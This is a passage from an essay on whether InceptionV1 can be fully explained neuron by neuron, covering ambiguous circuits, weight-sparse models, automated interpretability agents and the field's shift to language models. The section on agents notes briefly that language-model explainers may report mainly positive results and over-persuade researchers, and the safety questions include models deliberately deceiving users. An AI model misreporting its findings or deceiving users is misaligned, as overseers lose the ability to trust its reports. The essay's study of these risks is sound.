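A rule with four possible inputs is an extreme case, because a circuit has to produce only four correct outputs. ImageNet requires far more of a network. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when the team trained a network on several logic gates at once, although it stopped falling significantly after four. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. That task is closer to object recognition but is still a single yes-or-no decision, whereas InceptionV1 has to produce 1,000 scores from shared neurons.

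The network's weights define exactly one computation, but summaries of it are ambiguous because they leave out most of the network, and different summaries can leave out different parts. A faithful circuit for "zebra" therefore supports the claim that the network contains a way to recognise zebras, but not that this is the only way it does so. In these experiments, preferring the smallest circuit didn't narrow the possible explanations to one.

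Olah's layer-by-layer test is stricter because it requires an account of every neuron, including those that a circuit would leave out. Méloux's team similarly recommends ideas from causal abstraction, a theory under which an explanation must cover all of the network's internal states or give a causal justification for omitting some.

They also consider whether people need a unique explanation. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An auditor could likewise use two explanations that agree on every possible image. But auditors can test only some images, and they may also want to edit the network. An auditor who believed the network used the second procedure might try to make it accept two snouts by silencing the neuron for "both", but the edit would do nothing if the network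 used the first procedure.

### Concepts without names

Christiano suspects that many neurons are "complicated messes involving unfamiliar concepts", and that a person can understand only one small aspect of such a neuron at a time. If he is right, more effort won't produce the kind of description that worked for curves.

A counting argument gives some support to this worry. A unit with ten yes-or-no inputs can receive $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different combinations, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules for when it fires. With 26 letters and a space, there are only $27^{100}$, or about $2^{475}$, texts of 100 characters, so almost all the rules have no description that short in any language. But training doesn't pick rules at random, and a single neuron can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold, which excludes nearly all of them. So we can't expect short descriptions in general, but the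 argument doesn't show that trained networks lack them.

Some networks do things people don't know how to do. A reader's comment under Christiano's post describes one that identifies which neurotransmitter a nerve cell uses from electron microscope images. Its developers suspected that it relied on subtle differences in the size and shape of vesicles, the small sacs that hold the neurotransmitter. If so, the concept was unfamiliar, but people could still describe it. Sharkey and colleagues give a similar example, a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Researchers understood only in retrospect that it used Fourier transforms. Nobody had a name for high-low frequency detectors until Olah's team found them.

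These cases show that a neuron may lack a name only because nobody has looked at it closely. But they are a biased sample, because people write articles about the neurons they manage to explain. Olah admits that his plan for a complete explanation depends heavily on the assumption that humans can understand every feature.

A random sample would be better evidence. Researchers could draw 50 neurons at random from InceptionV1's later layers and try to write readable code for each that restores the network's full performance. If they succeeded with all 50, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the neurons in those layers can't be explained this way. Failures would be harder to interpret, because another team might succeed with the same neuron. But a high failure rate among experienced researchers would at least show that the curve neurons were not representative of the rest.

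### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to explain. Olah would accept this as a milestone if the network performed as well as an ordinary one and was as easy to train. He warns that making each operation simple may not help much, because most of the complexity comes from how the operations combine.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies how neurons combine into circuits. The researchers trained language models in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had few connections. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The researchers also confirmed that the circuits were necessary for the tasks, which a test of faithfulness alone wouldn't show.

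A model with mostly zero weights presumably has to be larger than an ordinary one to perform equally well, so comparing the two only at equal performance hides a difference in size. When the team held the number of nonzero weights fixed, a larger model was both more capable and easier to interpret, so making a model readable here seems to require making it larger.

Olah's demand for a reason behind every weight also looks less hopeless in such models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights make sense individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. It adds that the zeros are trivially interpretable because they do nothing, so a large fraction of all the weights can be explained. That total can mislead. If 99% of the weights were zero and half of the rest made sense, 99.5% of all the weights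 would be explained, but only half of the weights that do anything would be.

Both studies concern language models, and the trade-off might differ for an image network. A readable network also wouldn't explain InceptionV1, since two networks can give the same answers by different steps. The 2025 study partly addresses this problem with bridges, which are linear maps that translate between the activations of an existing model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it, so that a mixture of layers from both still works. Requiring the models to correspond at every layer is a much stronger constraint than requiring the same final answers, though each layer could still compute its result differently.

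### Handing the work to AI agents

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah called automation a good fallback but not his favourite option. He liked the idea of humans understanding things and was nervous about combining several immature ideas, each of which could fail. Since then, researchers have built agents that do some of the investigator's work.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces an agent called SAIA. A user gives it an image classifier and a concept such as "vase". The agent proposes visual attributes that might influence the classifier, designs experiments to test them and revises its proposals until it reaches a stable conclusion, for instance that the model favours suits in corporate settings. It then tests the conclusion on new images with and without the attribute, and scores how well it matches the classifier's behaviour.

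This procedure is more careful than naming a neuron after the photographs that activate it most, because the agent has to make predictions. But its conclusions, like those from a heat map, are about which properties of an image matter, not how the network computes with them.

Agents that label neurons would get closer to an algorithm, but their mistakes would carry over into explanations of circuits. An agent that described 95% of InceptionV1's 7,000 neurons correctly would get 350 wrong. If those mistakes fell at random, a circuit of five neurons would have a 23% chance of containing at least one. Mistakes are unlikely to fall at random, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a single explainer can repeat the same systematic error across everything it analyses, whereas human investigators are at least somewhat independent of one another. It also warns that language models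 may report mainly positive results, and that a polished report can persuade researchers to trust it too much.

They propose that experts check a random sample, for example 5% of the explanations. For InceptionV1 that would also be 350 neurons, among which the experts should find about 17 or 18 errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate, but most of the errors would remain. They also propose testing the agent on features that people have already explained. The curve neurons are an obvious choice, but an agent built on a language model may have been trained on the articles about them. A newly trained network with a few handwritten circuits hidden inside would be a fairer test.

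### The move to language models

Many of the people who might have finished explaining InceptionV1 moved on to other work. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, mechanistic interpretability began with vision models, and a large proportion of its researchers then turned to transformers. Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, when he left to help start Anthropic, a company that works on large models and their safety. His request for proposals still used InceptionV1 as its main example, but none of the five questions it listed as especially relevant to safety was about recognising objects. They included what makes a language model produce false statements and whether a model is deliberately deceiving its users.

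Christiano was also somewhat more excited about language models, because he expected their problems to be more like the long-term ones. But he thought newcomers might do better to stay close to the existing work on vision, where the core difficulties would be much the same.

By 2026, researchers had developed and tested most of the field's methods on language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks as limited. The same survey suggests that circuits in convolutional networks may be more modular than those in transformers, because each neuron receives input from only a small neighbourhood. If so, researchers moved on from what may be the easier case before finishing it. The lack of a complete explanation for InceptionV1 is therefore weak evidence that nobody could produce one.

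Researchers also disagree about whether a complete explanation is worth pursuing. Supporters of what the survey calls ambitious interpretability want a full, predictive theory of a model's internal algorithms, because a partial one can't rule out faults in the part it leaves unexplained. They accept that current tools fall far short of this, and propose starting with loose measures of success and tightening them over time. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability work on methods that are useful now, such as detecting or steering a particular behaviour, without trying to explain how the model produces it. Some critics think full understanding may be impractical, and that waiting for it would delay useful applications and the lessons learned from using them. They argue that partial understanding and good safeguards may be enough for ordinary services.

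In the interview, Olah says he would most like to understand everything in a model. If that proved impossible, he would settle for understanding one part that matters for safety, and failing that, for a method that catches some problems some of the time.

Whether an auditor needs to understand an image classifier's circuits depends on the question. The auditor can check whether a network recognises a tench by the fingers around it by covering the fingers and seeing if the answer changes, without knowing anything about the circuits. But to establish that the network has no other such shortcut, the auditor would have to know every route from the pixels to the word "tench". Testing can find more shortcuts, but it can't establish that all of them have been found.
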